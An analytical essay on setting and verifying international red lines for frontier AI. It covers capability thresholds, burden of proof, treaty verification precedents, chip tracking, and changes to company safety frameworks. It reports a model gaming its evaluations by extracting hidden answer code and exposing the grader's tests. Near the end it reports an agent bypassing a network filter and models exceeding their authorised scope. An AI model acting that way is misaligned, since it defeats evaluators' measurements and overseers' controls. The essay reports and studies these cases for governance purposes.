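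GPT-5.6 Sol cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same software. In one task it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. In another it hid code in its trial submissions to reveal the tests that METR would use to grade it. METR could treat these attempts in three ways:

- Counting them as failures, its usual rule, gives a time horizon of 11.3 hours, with a 95 percent interval from 5 to 40 hours.
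- Leaving them out gives 71 hours, with an interval from 13 to 11,400 hours. The upper end is more than five years of full-time work.
- Counting them as successes gives more than 270 hours, well beyond what the tasks can reliably measure.

If a treaty drew the line at 40 hours, roughly a working week, the model would fall below it under METR's usual rule and above it under the other two. Each rule is defensible. A model that exploits a flaw in the test has not shown that it can do the work, but it might have been able to do it without the exploit. Leaving out such attempts avoids that guess, but it left METR with no data on several of the long tasks that would have been most informative. If the line concerns hacking, breaking into the test is evidence of that ability.

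Both sides in the dispute over Soviet nuclear tests agreed on what a kiloton was, but for AI, the parties would first have to agree on what counts as success on a test. They might also have to agree on the instructions given to the model, since METR thinks the wording of its prompts and tasks can affect how often a model cheats.

METR did not consider any of the three figures robust, but it still judged that GPT-5.6 Sol was not far ahead of other leading models and did not meet OpenAI's Critical threshold for self-improvement. It based this judgment on other test scores that OpenAI supplied, and on the long-term trend in AI capabilities. This is a reasonable way to judge one model, but it assumes progress has been fairly smooth, so it would be least reliable for a sudden jump in capabilities. OpenAI also had the right to review and approve METR's report. METR says this did not change its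 conclusions, but it warns the public not to treat the arrangement as formal oversight.

### Who has to prove what

If tests can't settle whether a model has crossed a threshold, somebody has to decide what happens in the meantime. One rule would let a developer carry on until there is proof of danger. Another would require it to apply safeguards until it can rule the danger out. The leading developers have moved towards the second rule for some risks.

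In 2025 Anthropic released Claude Opus 4 with its third level of safeguards, ASL-3, because it could not rule out that the model gave the kind of help with weapons that called for them, according to a summary of Anthropic's *System card* (2025). That July OpenAI treated ChatGPT agent as High in biology, although it had no "definitive evidence" that the model could meaningfully help a novice cause severe biological harm. It reasoned that each recent model was only slightly more capable than the last, but that enough small steps would eventually cross the threshold.

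Boaz Barak of OpenAI wrote in a public post, quoted by Fortune (2025), that releasing the model without strong protections would have been "deeply irresponsible". NTI, a Washington nonprofit that works on nuclear and biological threats, praised the decision as a model for other developers. OpenAI applied the same designation to GPT-5. In February 2026 it extended the approach to cyber attacks, treating GPT-5.3-Codex as High because it had passed all three tests and might have reached that level.

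The laboratory trial gives some reason to think that OpenAI acted earlier than it needed to in designating GPT-5, but not enough to say that the safeguards were unnecessary. The AI group used GPT-5 without safety classifiers for the last two weeks, along with the older models, and did not complete the sequence more often. But GPT-5 arrived late, and the trial could easily have missed a doubling in the completion rate. The trial also measured the average effect on novices, whereas experts who tested ChatGPT agent for OpenAI were more worried about a resourceful novice who kept trying.

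Anthropic's more recent decisions show that the standard of proof can vary between thresholds. The company has one threshold for help with known chemical and biological weapons (CB-1) and another for help with novel ones (CB-2). In its June 2026 report on Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5, Anthropic treated the model as having reached CB-1 but judged that it had not crossed CB-2. It called the CB-2 decision "a much less clear judgment than for previous models" and thought that Mythos 5, without safeguards, could significantly help well-resourced attackers. Anthropic later reached the same conclusion about Claude Opus 5 on both thresholds.

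Anthropic's statement about Mythos 5 gives its best judgement of whether the model had crossed CB-2, which is a different question from whether the company could rule out a crossing. A model can be unlikely to have an ability even when no one can exclude it. Had Anthropic applied the "cannot rule out" standard to CB-2, it might have reached the opposite verdict. Outsiders would find either verdict hard to check because much of the evidence comes from evaluations that take a lot of expert time. MCNAIR singled out this dependence on human testers in its review of the public evidence on a later version, Mythos 5.1.

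### False alarms and misses

The right standard depends on the cost of being wrong. Suppose there is a probability *p* that a model has the dangerous ability. A miss, meaning no safeguards on a model that needs them, costs *M*, and a false alarm costs *F*. If the safeguards work, applying them is worthwhile when *pM* is greater than (1 − *p*)*F*, or when

*p* > *F* / (*F* + *M*).

If missing a dangerous capability would be 99 times as harmful as a false alarm, a developer should act once the probability that the system has the capability exceeds 1 percent. This threshold is close to the "cannot rule out" standard.

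A false alarm that triggers safeguards can do fairly little harm. OpenAI's *Cyber Safety* explains that when automated monitors detect suspicious activity by users of GPT-5.3-Codex, they send those requests to a less capable model, GPT-5.2. OpenAI expected this to affect a very small portion of traffic. A security researcher with a legitimate purpose may get worse answers, and a biologist may find that a model refuses an ordinary question, but most users lose nothing. A missed danger, however, could contribute to a pandemic, which safeguards added afterwards could not undo.

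A false alarm does much more harm under a ban, as it would with a compute threshold, because everyone loses the model. If a miss were only four times as harmful as a false alarm, a ban would be justified only when the probability that the model had the dangerous ability exceeded 20 percent. Because current tests are so weak, a ban on every model that nobody could show to lack a dangerous ability might cover most of the leading models, including some harmless ones. Negotiators could reasonably require safeguards on suspicion and reserve a ban for stronger evidence. For self-copying or uncontrolled self-improvement, they might still accept a ban on suspicion if they thought a single miss could do irreversible harm.

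These calculations need a value for *p*, which the tests don't provide. A developer that wants to release a model will tend to choose a low value, and a campaigner who wants to stop the release a high one. OpenAI's precautionary designations don't require an estimate, because a model that passes certain tests gets the safeguards whatever its true abilities. This makes the rule easier to apply, but it means a designation doesn't show whether a model has the dangerous ability. *Smokey, This is not 'Nam* points out that no clear public measurement shows when AI began to give novices significant help with biological weapons. Developers can manage without that date if they have already applied the safeguards, but a treaty that imposed a ban on the day a system crossed the line would need it.

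The burden of proof also affects how hard developers look for dangerous capabilities. If a regulator has to prove that a model is dangerous, the developer benefits from weak tests because they find nothing. If the developer has to show that the model is safe, it can't release the model on the basis of weak tests, so it has a reason to pay for larger trials, more attempts and better elicitation. But it also has a reason to choose dangerous tasks that its model will fail, since failure makes the model look safe. To prevent this, someone other than the developer would have to choose the tasks, the scoring rule and the number of attempts before seeing the results.

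## Checking that states and companies comply

Testers can only test the models they are given, and a developer that breaks an agreement is unlikely to give them the model that shows it. An agreement on red lines therefore also needs verification, a way for each party to check that the others are complying. Few governments would limit their own AI development without it. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O Without Mutually Trusted Processors* (2026) quotes US Vice President JD Vance, who was asked about pausing dangerous AI development and said he didn't know, partly because China might not pause as well.

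Wasil, Reed and colleagues (2024), in *Verification methods for international AI agreements*, write that verification should ideally give "early and reliable" warning. A reliable system is very likely to detect a breach. An early one detects it before the violator gains a meaningful advantage, which means that

time to detect + time to respond < time the violator needs to finish.

If a secret project would take six months and governments need two months to agree on a response, inspectors have to find it within four.

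Verification also has to protect secrets unrelated to a breach, such as military plans or a company's model weights. Inspectors of Soviet missiles did this under the 1987 treaty on intermediate-range missiles, which banned the SS-20 but not the SS-25, a missile that looked the same from outside. *AI Researchers Must Help Lead Arms Control to Mitigate Military AI Risks* (Fujimoto and Benz, 2026) explains that inspectors told the two apart by measuring the neutrons their warheads gave off.

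### Counting nuclear material

Countries that have promised not to build nuclear weapons declare their nuclear material to the International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA), along with the places where they keep it. The operators of these facilities keep accounts, and inspectors check them by counting and measuring. For each period they calculate

missing material = starting stock + additions − removals − final stock.

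Suppose a plant starts with 500 kilograms of plutonium, receives 200 and ships out 150. It should have 550 kilograms left. If inspectors find 540, the missing 10 kilograms may be a measurement error or residue in the pipes, but 10 kilograms is also more than the agency's "significant quantity" for a bomb.

Between visits, the IAEA relies on more than 1,400 cameras and 23,000 seals, according to Scher and colleagues. The seals show whether someone has opened a container, though they don't prevent it. The agency plans its checks around how quickly a country could turn each material into a weapon. It aims to detect missing separated plutonium within about a month and missing low-enriched uranium, which needs much more processing, within about a year.

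These accounts can reveal a false declaration. In 1992, inspectors' samples suggested that North Korea had separated plutonium more often than it admitted. The IAEA asked for a special inspection, and North Korea refused. But accounting is little help in finding material and sites that a country never declared. Iraq ran a secret weapons programme in the 1980s, partly at a site that inspectors visited regularly. In response, the IAEA produced a model protocol in 1997 that gives inspectors wider access to look for undeclared material. Even so, it was an exiled opposition group that exposed Iran's secret programme in 2002 (Wasil, Barnett and colleagues, *Governing dual-use technologies*, 2024). IAEA inspectors then confirmed that Iran had broken its obligations.

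Inspections also last only as long as both sides want them. New START, the last treaty limiting American and Russian long-range nuclear weapons, allowed each country 18 inspections a year. Russia halted them in August 2022, and the treaty expired in February 2026.

### Routine and challenge inspections for chemical weapons

Members of the Chemical Weapons Convention declare their weapons, their former weapons factories and the industrial plants that handle listed chemicals. OPCW inspectors watched members destroy their declared stockpiles until the work ended in July 2023. Inspectors also visit industrial plants, where they compare records with equipment and stocks and may take samples to check that nobody is making a banned chemical.

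Routine inspections cover only declared sites. For other sites, the Convention allows challenge inspections, in which any member can ask the OPCW to inspect any place in another member's territory with as little as 12 hours' notice. The accused state has no right to refuse, and the OPCW's Executive Council can stop the inspection only if three quarters of its members vote against it. The host can protect unrelated secrets by covering equipment or shutting down computers, and it may keep inspectors out of the site for up to 108 hours after they arrive in the country.

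No member of the Chemical Weapons Convention has ever requested a challenge inspection. A government that requested one might have to reveal how it knew about the site. Inspectors might find nothing, and the accused state might demand an inspection in return. When members suspected Syria of chemical attacks, the OPCW sent fact-finding missions instead. The procedure may still deter cheating, but nobody knows how well it would work against a state determined to hide something.

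### A treaty without inspectors

The Soviet Union broke the Biological Weapons Convention from the start, and the treaty had no inspectors to catch it. Its weapons programme included Biopreparat, a network of supposedly civilian institutes set up in the 1970s that eventually employed tens of thousands of people. In April 1979 anthrax leaked from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. Soviet officials blamed the deaths on contaminated meat.

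The United States publicly raised its suspicions in 1980, but it had no right to inspect the plant. The treaty let members complain to the UN Security Council, where the Soviet Union had a veto. In 1989 Vladimir Pasechnik, who ran one of Biopreparat's institutes, defected to Britain and described the programme. President Boris Yeltsin admitted to it in 1992, 17 years after the treaty came into force.

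From 1995, members of the Biological Weapons Convention negotiated a protocol that would have required them to declare relevant facilities and accept visits and investigations. The United States rejected the draft in July 2001, and the talks collapsed. American officials argued that the protocol would fail to catch cheats and would expose biodefence work and companies' trade secrets. The first objection had some merit, because a vaccine factory can use the same equipment as a weapons factory, and its staff can clean up before a visit. But without a protocol, members had no routine way to inspect a suspicious site.

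Inspections of AI raise the same two objections. A data centre can use the same chips to run a harmless chatbot or train a forbidden model, and an inspector with full access could steal a model's weights.

### Finding the chips

*Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) divides verification into checking declared uses of AI chips and ruling out undeclared ones. It covers only projects that use thousands of chips for months.

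A chip registry would record what chips exist, who owns them and where they are. Under MIRI's draft treaty, governments would have 120 days to register every cluster above the 16-chip limit and move it into a monitored facility. They would update the register every 90 days and give two weeks' notice before moving any chips.

New chips are fairly easy to track because few companies can make them. Taiwan's TSMC makes nearly all the most advanced processors, and only the Dutch company ASML makes the machines that print their finest patterns. Chips already sold are harder to find. Koopmanschap and Barten (2026) report in *How to Catch a GPU* that Epoch AI had traced 15.7 million of the world's 20.2 million leading AI chips to an owner, and they think investigators could trace all but about a million of the rest. Investigators may not know where a chip is even when they know who owns it.

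Governments could look for hidden data centres from above, since the chips need a lot of power and cooling. The table gives Koopmanschap and Barten's account of what an outsider might see, alongside a calculation of how long each cluster would take to reach two compute thresholds. The calculation assumes that each chip performs 10^15 operations a second and that linking the chips wastes no time.

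| H100-equivalent chips | Power | What an outsider might see | Time to 10^24 FLOP | Time to 10^26 FLOP |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 | 100 MW | A very large site that is difficult to hide | 3 hours | 12 days |
| 10,000 | 10 MW | Large cooling equipment on a small building | 28 hours | 4 months |
| 1,000 | 1 MW | Cooling units like those on a hospital or supermarket | 12 days | 3 years |
| 100 | 0.1 MW | A shipping container with ordinary air conditioning | 4 months | 32 years |

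To reach 10^26 FLOP within a few months, a violator would need a cluster that satellites would probably spot unless it was deliberately hidden. At the draft treaty's limit of 10^24, a violator could break the ban in under two weeks with a thousand chips in an ordinary-looking building. A lower threshold leaves a larger safety margin as algorithms improve, but it is much harder to police.

The evidence that satellites can find clusters of 10,000 chips comes from one study. Its software found every data centre above 10 megawatts in its sample but missed all four smaller ones. Intelligence agencies may do better. However, a state could hide a larger cluster underground, pump its heat into a lake or put it inside a power station. Electricity records would help, but other businesses, such as cryptocurrency miners, also use large amounts of power around the clock. US officials have identified 137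 mining sites, some using far more than 10 megawatts.

*Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) adds that the time available to respond shrinks during a pause if computing power keeps growing. If hidden chips become twice as fast, all the times in the table halve. The draft treaty would let its council slow this process by capping chip production. In Gan's economic model, countries can sustain a pause as long as the monitoring needed to deter cheating costs no more than either country gains from cooperating.

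### Checking what known chips are doing

Once inspectors know where a cluster is, they need to find out whether it is running a permitted model or training a forbidden one. They could compare the operations the chips could have performed with the jobs the operator declared, much as nuclear inspectors account for material. Ten thousand chips can perform about 7.8 × 10^25 operations in 90 days. If the accounts were accurate to within 5 percent, the error could be as large as 3.9 × 10^24 operations, nearly four times the draft treaty's limit. Inspectors at a large plutonium plant also face the problem that a small percentage error can exceed the amount they need to detect.

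Training records offer a more precise check. A developer would declare its code and data and save the weights at regular points during training. Inspectors would rerun randomly chosen stretches and check whether they got the same weights. If the developer had falsified 5 percent of the stretches, inspectors who reran 60 would have a 95 percent chance of rerunning at least one falsified stretch, since 1 − 0.95^60 ≈ 0.95. But chips don't always produce exactly the same result twice, and Baker and colleagues say researchers still need ways to spot data and code designed to fool such checks. Rerunning also can't reveal undeclared training runs.

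Inspectors could use other evidence to look for undeclared runs. Software has identified AI training from power use, network traffic and similar signals with 95 percent accuracy, according to *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute*, but nobody has systematically tested it against operators who disguise their work. *Fingerprinting All AI Cluster I/O* proposes monitoring the connection between a data centre's clusters and the outside world. This would give inspectors raw evidence of what the chips had done, but inspectors would still have to judge whether it was allowed.

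Inspectors could also make it impractical to train large models in a data centre by allowing only slow cables between its chips. With 2025 methods, chips have to exchange far more data to train a model than to run one, so the data centre could still answer users' questions. A training method that needed less communication would make this limit ineffective, which is one reason the draft treaty also restricts research.

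A chip could also report or limit its own use. In one design, thousands of security circuits on each chip count down an allowance of operations, and the chip needs a new licence to continue once the allowance runs out. Ten thousand circuits of 40,000 transistors each would use 0.5 percent of the transistors on an H100. This would work without an inspector on site, but it would miss older chips that lack the circuits, and nobody has a working prototype. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* cites an estimate of 18 months to four years for development and another four years for the chips to become widespread, which means 2032 at the earliest even if work started now.

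Wasil, Reed and colleagues cite Nvidia graphics cards as a commercial precedent. Nvidia built the cards to slow down when they detected that someone was using them to mine the cryptocurrency Ethereum. In 2021 the company accidentally released software that removed the limit from one model of card, and miners later found ways around it on others. A government trying to train a forbidden AI model would have far more resources than the miners did.

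### Inspectors and insiders

Under the draft treaty, inspectors would stay at registered data centres. If they could not tell what the chips were doing, the operator would have to switch the chips off. Checking that a chip is off is relatively easy, but the owner loses all use of it.

The draft also provides for challenge inspections, with access within 24 hours. A state could delete files in that time but probably couldn't remove 10,000 chips unnoticed, especially as officials could watch the site and search vehicles leaving it. The bigger weakness is that the treaty's executive council would have to approve each inspection by consensus. Its first two members would be the United States and China, so either could veto an inspection of itself. The Chemical Weapons Convention avoids this by requiring a large majority to stop an inspection.

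Inspectors could also test a declared model for dangerous capabilities at the developer's premises, so that the weights never leave the building. They would have to confirm that it was the same model the developer was using, for instance by comparing digital fingerprints of the weights. The tests may fail to draw out a dangerous capability, and they would not cover any model that the developer keeps hidden.

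A whistleblower could report a hidden model, or almost any other breach. Baker and colleagues consider whistleblower programmes relatively simple and ready to use, but their success depends on how many people know the secret and how loyal they are. If each person in a secret project independently has a 1 percent chance of reporting it in a given year, the chance that at least one does so is 87 percent in a project of 200 people and 18 percent in a project of 20.

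Governments can encourage people to report violations. The US Securities and Exchange Commission pays whistleblowers 10 to 30 percent of the penalties their information leads to, and the draft treaty would offer asylum to informants and their families. But a government running a secret project can choose loyal staff, watch them and threaten their relatives. Biopreparat kept its main secrets for about 15 years despite its enormous workforce, so a large project in a closed country won't necessarily leak in time.

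States can already use satellites, customs and financial records, spies, interviews, whistleblowers and on-site inspections. Cloud companies have billing records that show who used how many chips. These methods could probably find a very large training project that its owner had not hidden well. Together they might give some warning of a better-hidden one, but they can't reliably show what a foreign data centre is computing without exposing its secrets. The tools that could do this are the least developed, and EU and British authorities still have no independent way to check companies' figures for how much compute they have used.

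### When a breach leaves no physical trace

All these methods work best for a red line on inputs, because a large training run takes chips, electricity and a building. Restrictions on AI research are harder to check, since an important idea may need only a few people and ordinary computers. Scher (2026), in *Verifying Restrictions on Frontier AI Research*, lists 28 possible methods, including search warrants and reviews of training code, but warns that some are not ready and others may be undesirable. The draft treaty would have inspectors interview researchers and track where they work. It estimates that the leading AI companies have about 5,000 technical staff, a manageable number if governments cooperate.

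A model that crosses a red line on capabilities leaves no distinctive physical trace. Two models can use the same number of chips and the same amount of electricity even if only one of them can help a novice make a nerve agent. Inspectors would have to find the model and test it, with the uncertainty that testing involves. They could use the size of a training run as a warning sign only if the dangerous ability requires an unusually large run, and that becomes less true as algorithms improve.

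A few prompts typed into a permitted model may be enough to breach a red line on uses. A regulator could inspect the records of a company that runs the model on its own servers, but not those of a secret military network. Some forbidden behaviours, such as a system copying itself to another machine, may appear in computer logs, but the operator usually controls the logs. Scher and colleagues think it is much easier to verify that nobody is training a new model than that nobody is using an existing one for something dangerous. They therefore want to stop training before models become dangerous to run.

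### When anyone can copy the weights

Inspectors can watch a country destroy its nerve gas, but they can't confirm that someone has deleted every copy of an AI model's weights. The weights are stored as a file, and those of a leading open model fit on one hard drive. In February 2023 Meta offered the weights of its LLaMA model only to approved researchers, and about a week later someone posted them on a public forum. Thieves can also take weights that a company never meant to share.

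Once a model's weights are public, governments cannot verify compliance with a ban on possessing it, and probably cannot enforce one. They can still punish harmful uses they discover, and they can monitor large computing clusters to stop people from training the model much further. But someone with a few chips can run it without a company's monitoring, and can often remove its refusals with a little extra training.

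Epoch AI estimated in May 2026 that open models trail the best closed ones by about four months. If only closed developers accepted a red line, anyone might be able to download a model with the forbidden ability roughly four months after the first closed model reached it. The draft treaty gives governments about the same amount of time just to register and consolidate their chips.

If the leading companies stopped at the line, the lag could be longer than their current lead suggests. Gan points out that followers advance partly by learning from the leader, and that they have less to learn as the gap closes. Scher and colleagues guess that if the United States paused alone, the nearest Chinese company would catch up in around six months. Theft could cut the delay to almost nothing. The four-month estimate is an average, and open models may be closer to the frontier in chemistry than in hacking,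 or the reverse.

A line that covered only closed models could still be useful as a warning. If a company reported that its model had crossed the line, governments would have roughly four months before the same ability became freely available. That might be enough time to fix many of the software flaws the model could exploit, but probably not to develop and stockpile a vaccine.

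## Deciding what follows a crossing, and how a line may be moved

Suppose a test shows that a new model can guide a novice through making a nerve agent. If nobody has agreed on a response, the argument over what to do begins after a company has spent billions of dollars on the model and its rivals are close behind. A drafter can settle in advance whether the response is automatic, how severe it is, who declares a crossing, and who may change the line.

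### The drafter's choices

An automatic response deters better because a violator can't expect to talk its way out of the penalty. Suppose inspectors catch half of all breaches and governments act on 40 percent of those. A violator then faces a penalty one time in five, so the penalty has to be more than five times the gain to deter it. If governments were certain to act, a penalty of just over twice the gain would be enough.

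Governments can undo an automatic response when it hurts them. A 1994 American law required sanctions on any country outside the five recognised nuclear powers that tested a nuclear device. India and Pakistan both did so in May 1998, and President Clinton imposed the sanctions. By July Congress had exempted farm exports, because American farmers were about to lose wheat sales to Pakistan, and in October it let the president waive most of the rest. An automatic response can also be triggered by a mistake. For OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, an automatic ban could have depended on how testers scored the model's cheating. If the response is discretionary, officials can allow for doubtful evidence, but they can also let alliances and elections influence their decision.

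A halt gives the most protection but burdens the developer most, so it gives the developer the strongest reason to deny a crossing. Limiting who can use a model or what it will do preserves most of its benefits but depends on safeguards that users may defeat. Notification burdens the developer least and gives others time to prepare, but it doesn't remove the danger. A drafter can combine the three by requiring notice within a day, restrictions during an investigation, and a halt if the investigators confirm the crossing.

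The developer is usually the first to know that a model has crossed a line, but it also has the most to lose by admitting this. A political body has different conflicts of interest. Any permanent member of the UN Security Council, for example, can use its veto to protect itself or an ally. The 2015 nuclear deal with Iran reversed the effect of the veto. If one participant complained of a serious breach, UN sanctions would return after 30 days unless the Council voted to keep them lifted, and any permanent member could block that vote. Britain, France and Germany used this "snapback" in August 2025, and the sanctions returned a month later despite Russian and Chinese objections. An AI treaty could similarly restrict a model after an adverse test until a council voted to release it, but one hostile government might be able to start the process on thin evidence.

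### Syria's chemical weapons

On 20 August 2012 President Barack Obama told reporters that his red line in Syria's civil war was "a whole bunch of chemical weapons moving around or being utilized", and that crossing it would change his "calculus". He didn't say what quantity of weapons would count or what he would do in response.

Syria seems to have tested the line in small steps. In April 2013 the White House told Congress that intelligence agencies believed, with varying degrees of confidence, that Syria had used the nerve agent sarin on a small scale. In June it expressed high confidence, estimated that 100 to 150 people had died, and promised the rebels more military support. On 21 August, rockets filled with sarin hit the Ghouta suburbs of Damascus. The United States put the dead at 1,429, while other estimates were lower but still in the hundreds.

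Obama prepared missile strikes. The British Parliament voted against taking part, and on 31 August he announced that he would ask Congress for approval, which it was likely to refuse. On 9 September his secretary of state, John Kerry, remarked that Syria could avoid an attack by giving up all its chemical weapons. Russia took up the idea, and within a week Syria had applied to join the Chemical Weapons Convention. It declared about 1,300 tonnes of chemicals, and the last of them left the country in June 2014.

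Critics say Obama's failure to strike Syria taught other governments to discount American warnings. His defenders answer that missiles could not have removed 1,300 tonnes of chemicals and might have released some of them. The defenders have the better argument about the weapons, but the deal to remove the chemicals depended on a threat of force that Obama might not have been able to carry out.

The attacks continued. By April 2014, before the last declared chemicals had left the country, Syrian forces were dropping chlorine, which the treaty had not required Syria to declare. In April 2017 a sarin attack on Khan Shaykhun killed dozens of people. President Trump responded within days, unlike Obama, by firing 59 cruise missiles at the airbase it came from. That didn't prevent the attack on Douma a year later, after which the United States, Britain and France bombed three sites.

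Governments also disagreed about who could declare a crossing. The UN team that confirmed the use of sarin in Ghouta had no mandate to say who was responsible. A later joint body of the UN and the OPCW did, and in October 2017 it blamed Syria for the attack on Khan Shaykhun. Within a month, Russia vetoed the renewal of that body's mandate. In June 2018 the members of the Chemical Weapons Convention, where Russia has no veto, voted 82 to 24 to let the OPCW identify attackers itself.

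### Leaving a treaty, or letting it lapse

A state can also lawfully escape a red line by withdrawing from the agreement that sets it. Finke (2026), in *International Agreements to Limit Frontier AI*, surveyed eight agreements, from the Washington Naval Treaty to the Paris climate agreement. None specified when it would end because its purpose had been achieved. They mostly regulate what happens when a member wants to leave early.

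The Anti-Ballistic Missile Treaty of 1972 had no end date, but either side could withdraw on six months' notice if "extraordinary events" had jeopardised its supreme interests. The United States gave notice in December 2001. President George W. Bush argued that the treaty prevented the country from developing defences against terrorists and "rogue" states. No court or council had to agree that these were extraordinary events, and the treaty ended the following June. A day later, Russia responded by declaring that it was no longer bound by START II, a 1993 agreement to reduce nuclear warheads.

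Exit clauses make it easier for governments to sign a treaty, since they can leave if circumstances change. But these clauses don't always prevent disputes over withdrawal. North Korea announced its withdrawal from the Non-Proliferation Treaty in 2003, and many members still don't recognise it.

New START expired in February 2026 without either party withdrawing. It had a ten-year term and allowed extensions of up to five years in total, which the United States and Russia used up in 2021. Its expiry left the two largest nuclear arsenals without binding limits. A fixed term makes governments negotiate again, but the limit disappears if they fail to agree. In Shenzhen in November 2026, the United States, Russia and China agreed to a dialogue on reducing nuclear risks, but their joint statement gave no timetable for binding talks on cutting arsenals.

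### Tightening a limit without a new treaty

The Montreal Protocol of 1987, which protects the ozone layer, lets its members change the limits it sets. It originally required developed countries to halve their use of the main chlorofluorocarbons (CFCs), then common in refrigerators and spray cans, by the end of the 1990s. Expert panels review the science at least every four years. Members can then "adjust" the permitted amount or the deadline for a chemical already on the protocol's lists. If they can't reach consensus, two thirds of those voting can decide, provided that this includes a majority of developing countries and a majority of developed countries. About six months later the change binds every member, including those that voted against it.

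Members used this procedure in 1990 to turn the cut into a complete phase-out by 2000, and in 1992 they brought the developed countries' deadline forward to 1996. They could not use the procedure to add a chemical. To limit hydrofluorocarbons, which replaced CFCs but warm the climate, they had to negotiate an amendment in 2016, and it binds only the states that ratify it.

This would suit a compute threshold, which has to fall as algorithms improve. An adjustment clause could let members lower it on a technical panel's advice without waiting for every parliament to approve the change, and much faster than the twenty months diplomats took to list Novichoks. A line on something new, such as the computing a model uses after training, would still need an amendment. The ozone treaties, which no state has left, also had an advantage that AI may lack, because chemical companies could sell substitutes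 for the products they gave up.

### When could a limit on AI be relaxed?

Finke considers the opposite adjustment. In a paper for a July 2026 workshop, he assumes that NATO's members and China have agreed to cap training compute, much as MIRI's draft treaty proposes, and asks what should have to happen before they raise it. He also assumes that the signatories can't physically stop one another's training runs, so they comply mainly to protect their reputations.

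He grades possible conditions on whether they track the real danger (accuracy), whether everyone can tell they have been met, how much freedom they leave governments, and whether earlier treaties have used them successfully. He gives accuracy the most weight.

| Condition for relaxing the limit | Accuracy | Verifiability | Sovereignty | Precedent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | Medium | High | Low | Medium |
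| A fixed period passes | Low | High | Medium | High |
| A state cites extraordinary events | Low | Low | High | Medium |
| AI causes no serious incidents | Medium | High | Medium | Low |
| A single global project takes over AI development | Medium | High | Low | Low |
| Safety research and society's preparations have advanced enough | High | Medium | Medium | Low |

The most accurate condition is also the hardest to write. Finke suggests that it might require a capable model that resists attempts to extract harmful answers, but one experiment he cites shows the difficulty. Paid testers spent about 3,000 hours without finding a method that defeated a model's safeguards on all ten test questions. When the developers opened the challenge to the public, several people succeeded within five days. Companies would also have a strong incentive to satisfy the wording of any condition without making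 their systems safer. And if the condition were that no incidents occur, somebody who wanted the cap to stay could cause one.

Finke therefore recommends postponing the choice. The agreement would last five years, during which a new organisation would propose conditions covering rogue AI, catastrophic misuse and severe disruption to society. The conditions would need the parties' acceptance. If the parties couldn't agree, they could extend the agreement for two years or end it. In extraordinary circumstances a state could leave on four months' notice, about as long as the fastest construction of a frontier data centre has taken. This would give members some time to react if a country outside the agreement began to catch up. If there were no such country, he would leave out the right to withdraw.

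Postponement is sensible when nobody knows what adequate safety would look like, but a government that wants the cap to end could refuse every proposal and wait. Finke acknowledges that developers expecting it to end could stockpile chips and prepare training runs for the day it expired. Having the cap continue unless a large majority relaxed it would remove the incentive to wait for it to expire, but fewer governments might sign.

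### What OpenAI and Anthropic did

Companies can change their own lines without anyone else's consent. OpenAI had promised in its 2025 framework to halt development at the Critical level of cyber capability until it had specified safeguards for that level.

The framework had its first real test on 7 August 2026, when OpenAI said it could not rule out that its unreleased GPT-6 Astra was Critical, and paused internal work on the model that did not meet strengthened controls. According to *Path to Astra* (2026), OpenAI's own account, the company also suspended some reinforcement learning (training by trial and reward) for two weeks and held back its largest planned training run until 28 August. OpenAI named Astra its first Critical model on 1 September, and two days later began releasing it to selected organisations, with access for paying ChatGPT users to follow. The public version refuses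 advanced hacking requests. Only a small group of testers could use Astra's full cyber abilities, according to Axios's *OpenAI to limit access to Astra's most powerful cyber tools* (2026).

The release probably met the letter of the policy, which did not forbid releasing a Critical model. The policy required OpenAI to have "specified" adequate safeguards before further development, which is a weaker test than showing that they work. Whether OpenAI complied in August is harder to judge. For biology and for the High level in cyber, it had treated a model as over the line when it could not rule out a crossing. By that standard the duty to halt began by 7 August, yet OpenAI stopped only some of the work. It complied only if its strengthened controls already counted as the safeguards the policy demanded, and OpenAI itself decided whether they did. It was also revising the rules at the time, and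 an Axios report in August was headlined *OpenAI to rewrite its safety rules post-Hugging Face*.

Once Astra was on sale, the protection depended on the model's behaviour, even though the line concerned its capabilities. A successful jailbreak could release at least some of what OpenAI meant to withhold.

Anthropic changed its red line before it had to pause development of any model. Its earlier policy committed it to pause if it lacked adequate safeguards. The version that took effect on 24 February 2026 dropped that promise, and Anthropic would no longer pause unless it had a significant lead over its competitors, as Semafor (2026) reported in *Anthropic eases AI safety restrictions to avoid slowing development*. One argument for the change is that if a careful company stops alone, less careful ones may take the lead in AI development. But the old promise mattered most in a close race,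 and the new policy no longer requires a pause in that situation. OpenAI's 2025 framework has a milder exception that lets the company relax its requirements if a rival releases a dangerous system without comparable safeguards.

This evidence suggests that companies move voluntary lines when the lines start to restrict them, and neither company needed anyone's permission to do so. A sceptic would add that companies make promises when the danger is distant and the promises are easy to make, then reinterpret or remove them once keeping them would cost money.

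The same companies also accepted setbacks to their own work. Anthropic reported on 31 August that it had halted external cyber evaluations and paused its riskier reinforcement learning for several weeks. In late September OpenAI paused training and other work involving tools on its most capable models, and said it would resume only with additional safeguards. *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (Press Trust of India, 2026) traced the pause to an agent that had got past a network filter on 20 September and queried an outside chatbot. The Associated Press linked it to agents that had probed US government websites over the summer. OpenAI then shelved the planned October release of GPT-6.1 Astra because the model had not reliably stayed within its authorised scope in internal tests, according to a Wall Street Journal report relayed by Reuters.

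These decisions are hard to dismiss as public relations, since delaying a model loses sales and gives rivals time. But most followed an embarrassing incident or an alarming test of behaviour rather than the crossing of a capability threshold the company had already published. The exception is the August restraint on Astra, which lasted weeks. The record is good evidence that developers will stop for a while after something goes wrong, but it gives little reason to expect a company to stop for a year because a written policy requires it, when there has been no accident and a competitor is a few months behind.

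### The US–China incident channel

Notification is the only response the United States and China have agreed on. After Xi's state visit to Washington in September 2026, they announced regular talks on AI and a "bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' statements, which differ mainly in vocabulary. The White House refers to "SI incidents" and the Chinese State Council to "AI incidents".

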